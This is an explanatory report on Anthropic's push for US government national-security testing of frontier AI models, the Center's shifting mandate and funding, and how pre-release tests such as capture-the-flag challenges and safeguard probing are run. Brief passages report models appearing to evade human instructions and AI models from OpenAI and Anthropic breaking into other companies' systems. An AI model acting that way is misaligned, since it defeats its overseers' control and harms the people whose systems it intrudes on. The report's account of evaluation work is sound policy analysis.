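# Anthropic's proposals for government national-security testing of AI models and for help with lab security

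## What Anthropic asks the US government to do, and why

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that builds the Claude AI models, has asked the US government to test the most capable AI models for abilities that could help someone attack a country, for example with a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. It has also asked the government to help AI companies stop foreign states from stealing those models. It has made these requests in letters to federal offices, in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more recently in proposals for legislation.

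Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training one takes an enormous amount of computation and produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission and without the checks the developer puts between the model and its users. The requests for government testing and for help with lab security therefore depend on each other. A government that finds a dangerous ability in a model and persuades the developer to restrict it has achieved little if a foreign intelligence service already has the weights.

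### The agencies

The most important office here is a small Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. Its name has changed twice, so "the Center" is the safest label. President Biden's administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*). The third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" as the government's term. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply. By 12 October, press reports such as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*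 were calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The Center's job has hardly changed with its name. The tasks on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The Center signs voluntary agreements with developers. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on risks it calls demonstrable, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and looks for backdoors in them. Nothing on the list lets the Center compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release.

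The Center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory founded in 1901. NIST keeps the official time with atomic clocks and helps set the country's data encryption standards, as The National noted in *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). (That headline refers to a consortium of outside partners that NIST also runs, not to the Center.) NIST's experience suits the work. In *An AI policy tool for today*, an earlier appeal for more NIST funding, Anthropic argued that officials cannot manage what they cannot measure, and that NIST has more than a century of practice in developing ways to measure.

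Other agencies hold knowledge that the Center lacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and their design secrets. The intelligence agencies (collectively, the Intelligence Community) follow foreign weapons programmes and foreign hackers. They can help with both requests by telling testers what an attacker would need to know and telling a lab who is trying to break in.

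In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the Center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. La Nación ran the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some critics fear that politics will now influence the Center's findings. Others expect the Center to gain prominence, and perhaps money.

### The argument of March 2025

Anthropic made its fullest early case for both requests on 6 March 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, and Anthropic (2025) replied with a ten-page submission. It covered six areas: government testing, export controls on chips, lab security, energy supply, the government's own use of AI, and economic data. Anthropic did not set out the reasoning for testing and security as a single argument, but it comes down to four claims:

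- AI systems far more capable than those of early 2025 may exist by late 2026 or 2027.
- Some coming models, American or foreign, will be able to help with weapons and cyberattacks.
- Judging how much they help takes knowledge that the government holds, part of it classified.
- A rival state that steals even one frontier model gets much of what export controls deny it.

Anthropic concluded that the government should build the ability to test AI models now, before it knows whether it will need it, and should treat defending the labs as partly its own job. The claims about arrival and about weapons are forecasts. The claim about classified knowledge concerns the present, and the claim about theft describes what would follow if a thief succeeded. Some of these claims have held up better than others since.

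Anthropic used the term "powerful AI" for systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use any digital interface available to a person at a desk, work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through digital connections. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that these systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, it stated the forecast more firmly, writing that it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027.

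At the end of 2026, the website version of the prediction looks too early, while the hedged version could still prove right. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* put the same milestone one or two years away, between mid-2027 and mid-2028, provided that more computing power kept producing more capable models. Outside evidence suggests that the pace has picked up. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and credited much of the gain to help from AI itself. METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, and well-specified tasks are narrower than Nobel-level work across the sciences, but the estimate draws on data that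 outsiders rarely see.

Anthropic's forecast about weapons covered a longer period. It expected dramatic advances over the next two to four years (2027 to 2029), above all in biology and cyberattack, and cited evidence from early 2025. Its own testers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes supported this finding. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weaponisation, even when the questioner's malicious intent was clear.

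R1 is a weaker example than it may seem, because Anthropic acknowledged that the model was willing to help but had no ability that mattered to national security. Anthropic's argument uses it as a preview of a later model that could combine that willingness with real skill. If the maker of such a model released it openly, no voluntary agreement with an American company would bring it to the government's attention, so Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any model quickly, including foreign ones.

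By June 2026, Amodei thought the cyber half of this forecast had come true. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models pose very real risks to cybersecurity. He believed that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own might also be close.

The submission is least explicit about classified knowledge. Anthropic asked that NIST consult the Intelligence Community and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and that federal testers have classified computing facilities, but it did not explain why or mention the NNSA. The reason is clearest for nuclear weapons. A model may give a fluent answer about the inside of a warhead, but nobody without a clearance can check whether it is right, so developers cannot write that test themselves. The government has since accepted at least the practical need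 for classified testing. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it noted that they support testing in classified environments.

The argument from classified knowledge is much weaker for cyberattack, since private security firms find and study software flaws every day. Amodei seems to agree, as his 2026 proposal would let either a government agency or government-licensed private organisations do the testing. So classified knowledge is a good reason for the government to run some tests itself, but not all of them.

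Anthropic wrote that the theft of even a single model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime". Since Trump's first term, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to slow the development of powerful AI in rival states, chiefly China. A rival that copied a frontier model's weights would have the model without needing the computing power that those controls deny it.

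One theft of a model would harm the American lead in AI but not undo it. The thief would still need chips to run the model, a point Anthropic stressed a page earlier when it asked the government to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that is good at running models. The stolen model would also become outdated. According to WPXI, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so one theft would gain a Chinese developer about a year at most. Only repeated theft would cancel the lead for good, unless the stolen model could itself speed up AI research, in which case a few months might matter a great deal.

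For testing, Anthropic wanted the government to keep the Center and give it evaluations, secure computers and expert staff. Its longer list of security requests ranged from sharing intelligence about threats to faster security clearances for people in industry. Anthropic did not yet ask for mandatory testing. It wrote that developers like itself should be required to test if there is evidence of critical national-security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence.

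### From gathering evidence to blocking a release

Fifteen months later Anthropic was asking for compulsory tests and for a government power to stop a model. Amodei says that disclosure and voluntary testing were the right policy while the risks were vague, and that binding rules became right once the risks were visible. The record is mostly consistent with this, but in June 2023 Anthropic (2023) had already advised a Commerce Department agency to mandate external red-teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model do harm, before the release of any advanced system. It wanted good testing services to exist before the requirement took effect. Anthropic has thus been open to compulsory testing from early on, and in 2026 it added a consequence for failing the test.

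In the years between, it emphasised evidence. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called for industry, government and academia to develop a testing regime together. That year the company also let the American and British governments test Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). The March 2025 submission belongs to this phase, as does Anthropic's support for state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

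Amodei gave two reasons for having waited. First, AI in 2023 looked to policymakers like a new consumer app, and few of them would have voted for strict rules. Second, he thought strict rules written then would have targeted the wrong things. He based this on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, trivial ones could take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the largest risks were missing from the list. Congress would find such mistakes harder to fix in a statute than a company would in its own policy, which it can rewrite in weeks.

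After Mythos Preview, Amodei said in June 2026 that the risks were "clearly here". He proposed a system modeled on aviation, in which developers would have to submit the largest models to outside testing in four areas (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The executive order Trump signed the same month was far from what Amodei had proposed. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order asked for about a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step.

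The stated reason fits cyberattack better than his other three areas, because Mythos Preview was evidence about cyberattack. He said the serious risks from biology and loss of control were still to come, so the case for binding rules there still rested on a forecast, though one made more credible by the cyber forecast having come true. Since then, some evidence has appeared in two of the other areas. The Associated Press wrote in November of mounting examples of models that appeared to evade human instructions, which is relevant to loss of control, and METR's estimate is relevant to automated research. Readers still have to take the most on trust about biology.

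In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators placed inside the companies, speed limits on the use of AI to build its successors, and a ban on models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. He still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

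Critics who want more responded quickly. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objected to Amodei's strategy, which relies on a leading company with good safety practices raising its rivals to its standard. He replied that a company racing to lead makes the others race too, toward a standard he finds woefully inadequate. Lutnick made the opposite complaint in 2025, that national security serves as a pretext for regulation, and he still heads the department that houses the Center.

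### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic sells AI to the government that it asks to test AI. Federal agencies were already among its customers in March 2025, and the submission in which it asked for testing was also a sales pitch. It asked the administration to identify every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, to add AI to that work, and to include money for substantial AI purchases in the president's budget. Its security and commercial interests overlap in its request for procurement rules that reward suppliers for strong security, which would favour companies that have already paid for it.

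Anthropic would also be subject to the rules it proposes, and they might burden it less than others. Jones observed in 2025 that a testing rule would change little for Anthropic, which had already let two governments test a model, though she added that OpenAI had agreed to the same. The wider suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry leader helps write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of this. His proposal partly addresses the accusation, since testing would apply only above a threshold of computing power. A start-up with a small model would be exempt, but a rival just behind Anthropic would face the same requirements as Anthropic.

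Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, when it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. It had repeatedly told investors beforehand that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Two months before the debut, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei calls for a slower race while running the company that is winning it. A delay does set Anthropic back, and Amodei calls six weeks substantial when rivals are only a few months behind. But on the day he announced the delay, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell, because he had also written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期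 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Testers can find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon regardless of these interests, but the interests are relevant to who chooses the tests, where the threshold lies, and how much of a developer's own account the government accepts. Anthropic also does not always get its way with the government. In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the directorship of the Center within days, after the White House realised that he had once worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Anthropic is asking for a stronger tester inside a department that has already used its powers against the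 company, so it has its own reason to want the safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions in Amodei's June proposal.

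## Giving the government the means to test AI models

When Anthropic wrote to the White House in March 2025, the future of the AI Safety Institute, as the Center was then called, was in doubt. The institute had grown out of an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Anthropic therefore first asked the administration to preserve the institute. It also asked for evaluations and a testing protocol written with the security agencies, computers cleared to hold secret material, and a team with expertise in both national security and AI. The government has since acted most on the requests that cost little. It kept the office, signed more agreements and issued new mandates, but there is much less sign of funding for staff and computers.

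### Keeping the office and its agreements

Anyone can download an openly released model such as DeepSeek R1 and test it without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, so outside testers need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. The institute got that permission through memoranda of understanding, which set out how two parties will work together. Anthropic asked the administration to build on these memoranda.

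The institute announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

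An office that tests a company's models over several years can notice a sudden jump in ability that a single test would not reveal. The request is therefore met if the office stays open, the old agreements stay in force and more developers sign. The administration has largely done this. The office was renamed CAISI in 2025 but stayed inside NIST, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. CAISI announced that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The 2024 and 2026 announcements name five companies in total, and Meta is not among them.

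The office survived, however, with a different mandate. In 2024 NIST described the office's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety across a range of risks. The 2025 mandate narrowed the focus to "demonstrable" risks. The Center also became responsible for representing American interests against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. That is an odd job for a tester, because the Center would be defending the same companies it tests.

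Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, viewed the change favourably. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited support from both parties. That description is fair for cyber and biological testing, but less convincing for risks that nobody had yet demonstrated in 2025, such as models that evade their operators' control, which had no obvious place on the new list. Anthropic did not object to the narrowing. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed the Center's role in the Plan and encouraged the Center to concentrate on "the most unique and acute national security risks". A year later, Amodei also wanted compulsory tests for loss of control.

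A commerce secretary can also easily change the Center's role. One renamed it and rewrote its tasks by press release, and the Center has already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the new directives. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make the Center a permanent unit of NIST, MeriTalk reported. Such a law would protect the Center from being closed by a commerce secretary, but it would not by itself require companies to cooperate.

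### Writing the tests and the rules for using them

Anthropic asked NIST for a set of national-security evaluations, meaning tasks for the model and a way of scoring its answers, and a protocol for using them systematically. A protocol sets which models the government tests, how long before release, in which version, and who sees the results. Without one, the tester has to negotiate each test separately, and a model may score low only because the company allowed less time. Anthropic also wanted NIST to consult the security agencies, whose staff know which steps in an attack are hard enough to stop an attacker. Without that knowledge, NIST might build a test from questions that any textbook answers, which would make every model look dangerous.

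Three things would show that NIST had done its job: evaluations for each main kind of weapon, a written protocol that testers apply to every comparable model, and enough published detail for outsiders to judge the results. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on questions it has seen, and some questions would teach an attacker something useful. Those concerns don't apply to the rules about which models qualify for testing and when.

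The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 listed the evaluation of national-security risks in frontier models among its goals. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Plan called for the Center to carry out these evaluations in partnership with the developers. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the White House also wanted the Center to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Anthropic had not requested this work. Steptoe also pointed out that the Center cannot issue regulations, although its findings might prompt action by an agency that can.

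In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, listed the evaluation section first among the Plan's strengths, but added that the Plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did. Agencies have since done some of this work. The Center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which experts from several agencies give it regular feedback, and evaluators from across the government may take part in its tests. This is close to the consultation Anthropic had in mind.

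In June 2026, however, Trump set up a second testing process and gave the leading role to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks. His order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to create a classified way of measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

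Under the same order, a developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and the two jointly choose which partners get early access. The aim is to let defenders of important systems find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. All of this is voluntary, and the order may not be read as authorizing a licensing scheme.

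Anthropic had proposed that NIST write the tests and the security agencies advise. For testing cyberattack capabilities, Trump reversed the roles. NIST's director is consulted on designing the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult him before designating a model. There is a reasonable case for this, since the NSA has professional hackers, cleared staff and secure computers, and can judge an AI system's attack on a network better than a standards laboratory can. The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into networks, so its interest in early access goes beyond safety. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), the NSA continued to work with Anthropic after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to remove the company from military workflows.

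The order's larger gap is that it covers only cyber abilities. Testing for biological and chemical weapons risks stays with the Center, but the order sets no deadline or threshold for that work and makes no official responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's original case for testing relied heavily on biology. For biology, the government has the Center's evaluations but, as far as outsiders can tell, no protocol.

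Outsiders cannot see much of the cyber protocol either. On 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft. Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only companies that chose to take part would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision baffling and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy looked worse because, in the previous weeks, OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic had then admitted to three similar break-ins by its own models.

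The Center published technical assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but revealed little about how it evaluates models in general, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. It then stopped publishing, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The Associated Press report in La Nación contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, share the data with the public and use the data to set national standards.

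The protocol may also be incomplete. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long chains of steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

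### Computers cleared for secrets

When a tester asks a model about the inside of a nuclear weapon and a cleared expert marks the answer, the question, the answer and the mark may all be secret. The model therefore has to run on machines that the government has approved for secret data, because a company's ordinary website would send the question through servers run by people without clearances. Anthropic asked for both classified cloud and on-premises computing. Classified cloud computing means renting capacity in a commercial provider's secure data centres, which is the easier way to get hundreds of chips for a short time. On-premises computing means using machines in the government's own buildings, which suit the most sensitive material but cost money even when idle.

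A developer must also be willing to have its model tested in a classified setting. That usually means copying the weights onto machines the developer does not run, and each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal them. The company is therefore making a concession when it agrees to this, and the government's own security has to be good enough to justify it.

An approved facility with enough chips to run the largest current models, and a completed test inside it, would show that the government has met this request. Most of the evidence so far shows only that testing is permitted. The Center's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, but its May 2026 agreements allow classified testing. The June order requires a classified process for measuring cyber abilities, which can't be carried out without suitable machines. But the order makes its tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations",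 meaning that the money has to come from funds Congress provides, and it doesn't specify an amount of money or computing.

Anthropic asked that "the federal government" have these computers, and did not insist that the Center own them. Machines at the NSA, or at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has its own classified facilities, would satisfy the request as worded. The Center's testers would then have to borrow them. That would probably be possible for an occasional test, but harder if the owners needed the machines just as a company was waiting to release a model.

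### Staff, and what $10 million buys

A biologist can judge whether a model's advice would get an amateur past the laboratory step where amateurs usually fail, but she may not know how to get the model's best answer, and so may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. A machine-learning engineer may know how to get the best answer but be unable to judge how dangerous it is. Anthropic therefore wanted one team inside the government with both kinds of knowledge, able to look for weaknesses in models and keep assessing them after release. Filled posts, low turnover and a permanent director would be evidence that such a team existed.

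Here too the White House agreed in principle. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Action Plan called for NIST and other agencies to prioritize recruitment. The June 2026 order also told the government's personnel office to widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, though for federal agencies generally and not for the Center. The Center's funding has not increased to match. It receives $10 million a year, the Associated Press reported in November, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI.

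Some rough arithmetic gives an idea of what that sum can do. The figures below are illustrative assumptions and not the Center's accounts.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 specialists | $300,000 each, covering a salary near the top of the ordinary federal scale (just under $200,000), benefits and office costs | $7.5 million |
| Outside experts, travel, secure rooms, administration | a flat sum | $1 million |
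| Computing | whatever is left | $1.5 million |

Lutnick's mandate gives the Center at least six kinds of work: cyberattack, biology, chemistry, foreign models, hidden backdoors and voluntary standards. Twenty-five people spread evenly across these would make teams of about four. Federal pay is far below what the leading AI companies offer. If the Center could pay $600,000 for each specialist, it could afford 12 people, or two for each subject.

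The $1.5 million computing budget looks ample for testing models with questions, but less so for testing agents. At $3 an hour for one advanced chip, it rents 57 chips around the clock for a year, enough to keep several large models running and answering questions. In a long cyberattack exercise, however, an agent may work for hours. If each attempt costs $500 in computing, and the testers run 50 exercises ten times each because results vary between attempts, testing one model costs $250,000 and the budget covers six models a year. At $50 an attempt, it would cover 60. If the Center instead bought machines for a classified room, at an assumed $400,000 for a server with eight chips, it could afford three before paying for electricity.

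These figures leave out help the Center gets for free. Other agencies lend experts, and a developer that runs its own model for the testers may pay for the computing. Such help probably explains how so small an office had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if all of them came after the first agreements. But the less the Center can fund on its own, the more it depends on the companies it is testing. By the same calculation, eight times the money would pay for 200 specialists and $12 million of computing, and the Center could then run more of its tests without the companies' help.

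The companies themselves want the Center to have more money. In its reply to the Action Plan, Anthropic encouraged the administration to keep investing in the Center, and by August 2026 OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give it more money and support, according to the Associated Press. Firms don't usually lobby for more funding for an office that examines them. These companies may share the concern about weapons, and they also benefit from expert testing at public expense by an office that cannot fine them or stop a release. Neither motive makes the request wrong. The sums are tiny by the industry's standards. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised on the stock market in November is about 8,000 times the Center's present annual funding.

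More money would not fix the turnover in the Center's leadership. Collin Burns lost the directorship in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, left after three months without a public explanation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the Center's acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In November the Center still had no permanent director, and the Associated Press reported other departures.

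The removal of Burns, reportedly over his past work at Anthropic, matters for recruitment as well as leadership. Conflicts of interest are a legitimate concern when examiners come from the companies they examine, and governments normally handle them by making officials sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. Barring such examiners altogether does much more harm in this field, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned by working at a company that builds one.

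### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026 CNA carried a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the Center about six months earlier, roughly when Burns was leaving and Fall arriving. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

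Supporters of the change hope it will bring the Center prominence and money, and there is evidence that the Center needed the prominence. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government, and NDTV noted that the Commerce Department was among the participants but the Center was not. An office that tests models for their ability to attack software should have been included. The June order likewise gave the main decision on cyber abilities to the NSA. The Center's findings are more likely to affect what the president does if people near him understand them.

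The benefits have yet to appear. By the time of the Associated Press report, Kratsios and Cairncross had been involved for about half a year, and the Center still had a $10 million allocation, an acting director and no recent publications. Taking three senior people out of the Center also weakens it, since they would be roughly one in eight of its specialists if it has about 25, as in the budget above.

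The critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress the Center's findings out of deference to the technology industry. Suppression is more likely, because outsiders won't notice that an unpublished report is missing, and a company whose model did badly has no reason to complain. Altering a result quietly is harder, because the company whose model the Center tested usually learns the result and may well object, at least if the change makes its model look worse. The Center's reports had already stopped by August, two months before news of the move, so the location of its leaders cannot fully explain why they stopped.

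The Center was never strongly independent. Lutnick, a political appointee, controlled its mandate, and the White House could remove its director within days even when the office was part of the Commerce Department. Being part of NIST gave it some distance from daily politics and a parent institution that had long published measurements. The move to the White House reduces that distance. Political pressure could also work against a company, as Anthropic's quarrels with the administration suggest.

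Trump has put his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force and given a role to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national-security matter, which calls for executive discretion and secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. Anthropic helped make the national-security case by arguing for government testing on those grounds, and an office that tests for weapons will always need to keep some things secret. But the secrecy now also covers the rules of the cyber framework, which would be far less useful to an enemy than the test questions.

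The Center's purpose has also become less clear as companies hire their own evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing plays if the largest developers are also being encouraged to set up internal evaluation or bring in outside firms. Part of the answer is that a developer can limit a hired firm's access or end its contract, but has no such control over a government office that Congress funds and that can consult the intelligence agencies. Yet all of the Center's agreements are voluntary, and that advantage shrinks if a developer can decline to sign or withdraw later.

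## Testing a model before its release

A developer that signs an agreement with a government tester has to settle which version of the model the testers get, how long they have it and how much they learn about its safeguards. The testers choose which dangers to look for. They measure what the model can do, try to get past its safeguards, and compare the results with those of other models and people. Then they report to the developer, who decides whether to release the model. A poor choice at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

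The fullest public record of the procedure dates from 2024. The Center, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their methods and results in a joint technical report. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark noted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet earlier that year. Both models are long out of date, but testers still have to take the same steps.

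### Which version, and how much access

Developers keep changing a model until they release it, and often afterwards. Testing it early gives the developer time to act on the findings, but the results from later tests describe the model that customers will use. The model can change a lot in between. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says that an early internal version of Claude Mythos Preview was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities, and that the version from April 2026 was much stronger than that. Some people who thought Mythos Preview was unremarkable had the early version in mind, and they were right about it.

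Testers' access also varies in depth. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only the finished product. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave both institutes versions of its models with no safeguards, some safeguards and all of them, together with internal documents on how the protections worked and where they had failed before. The testers could also see the scores each conversation received from Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate AI systems that sort conversations into harmful and harmless. Testers with this access find more weaknesses in the same number of days, but a model without safeguards would also be more useful to a thief.

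The 2024 testers also had what they called a limited period of access, and they expected ordinary users to discover techniques the testers had missed.

### Choosing what to look for

In 2024 the institutes' tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. They included software development because a model that cannot attack a network itself may still help someone build a model that can.

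Even within one area, testers check only some of the relevant skills. UK AISI listed nine skills useful in a cyberattack but left three out of the 2024 test: tricking people into giving access, writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical infrastructure such as power systems. A reader who sees only a low overall score could easily overlook these omissions.

Testers also tend to measure whatever they already have a test for. US AISI took its biology questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical research that did not cover weapons. Tests that come closer to the actual danger take a long time to build. The Center and Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, announced a partnership in February 2025, and their first test, a chemistry test named DualChem, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that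 the government chose chemistry and that the test has 600 questions, written by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctorates. Scale tried it on about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best answered about two-thirds. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale would like to build many more such tests for the government, so it has a commercial reason to present this one as a template.

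Public test questions let anyone check the results, but developers can train on them, which private questions prevent. In 2024, UK AISI used 15 public cyber challenges and 32 private ones, and Claude did slightly worse on the private ones. This could be because the model had seen some of the public challenges in training, but 47 tasks are too few to be sure.

### What the model can do

To find out what a model can do, testers need it to attempt their tasks rather than refuse them. They can ask the developer for a version without safeguards, or use harmless tasks, such as the LAB-Bench questions, that need the same skills as harmful ones.

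US AISI gave Claude 1,166 multiple-choice questions. The model did significantly worse than human experts at planning how to copy DNA, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures, and roughly matched them at reading tables. It slightly beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, but only because the testers had given it ordinary software for handling such data. Without the software, it fell well short of the experts. Testing it only that way would have understated what the model could do for any user with the same free programs.

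A good score would not show whether the model helps anyone in a laboratory, because multiple-choice questions let a model eliminate wrong answers, and knowing which step went wrong is different from carrying it out. The joint report therefore recommended uplift studies, which compare how well people do practical laboratory work with and without the model. These studies are slow and expensive, and nobody could complete a large one in the few weeks before a release.

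Cyber tests can be more realistic because the model can act on a computer system. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the testers hide a string of text in a system, and the model has to break in and find it. The test software sends the model a description of the task. The model replies with its reasoning and a command, and the software runs the command on an isolated machine and sends back the output. This continues until the model finds the text or reaches the step limit.

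US AISI tested Claude on 40 such challenges from professional competitions, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 100 messages per attempt. Claude solved 13 of them (32.5%) at least once, while the best of the three other models in the comparison solved 14 (35%). Claude's average success rate on a single attempt was 26.5%. It solved no challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes.

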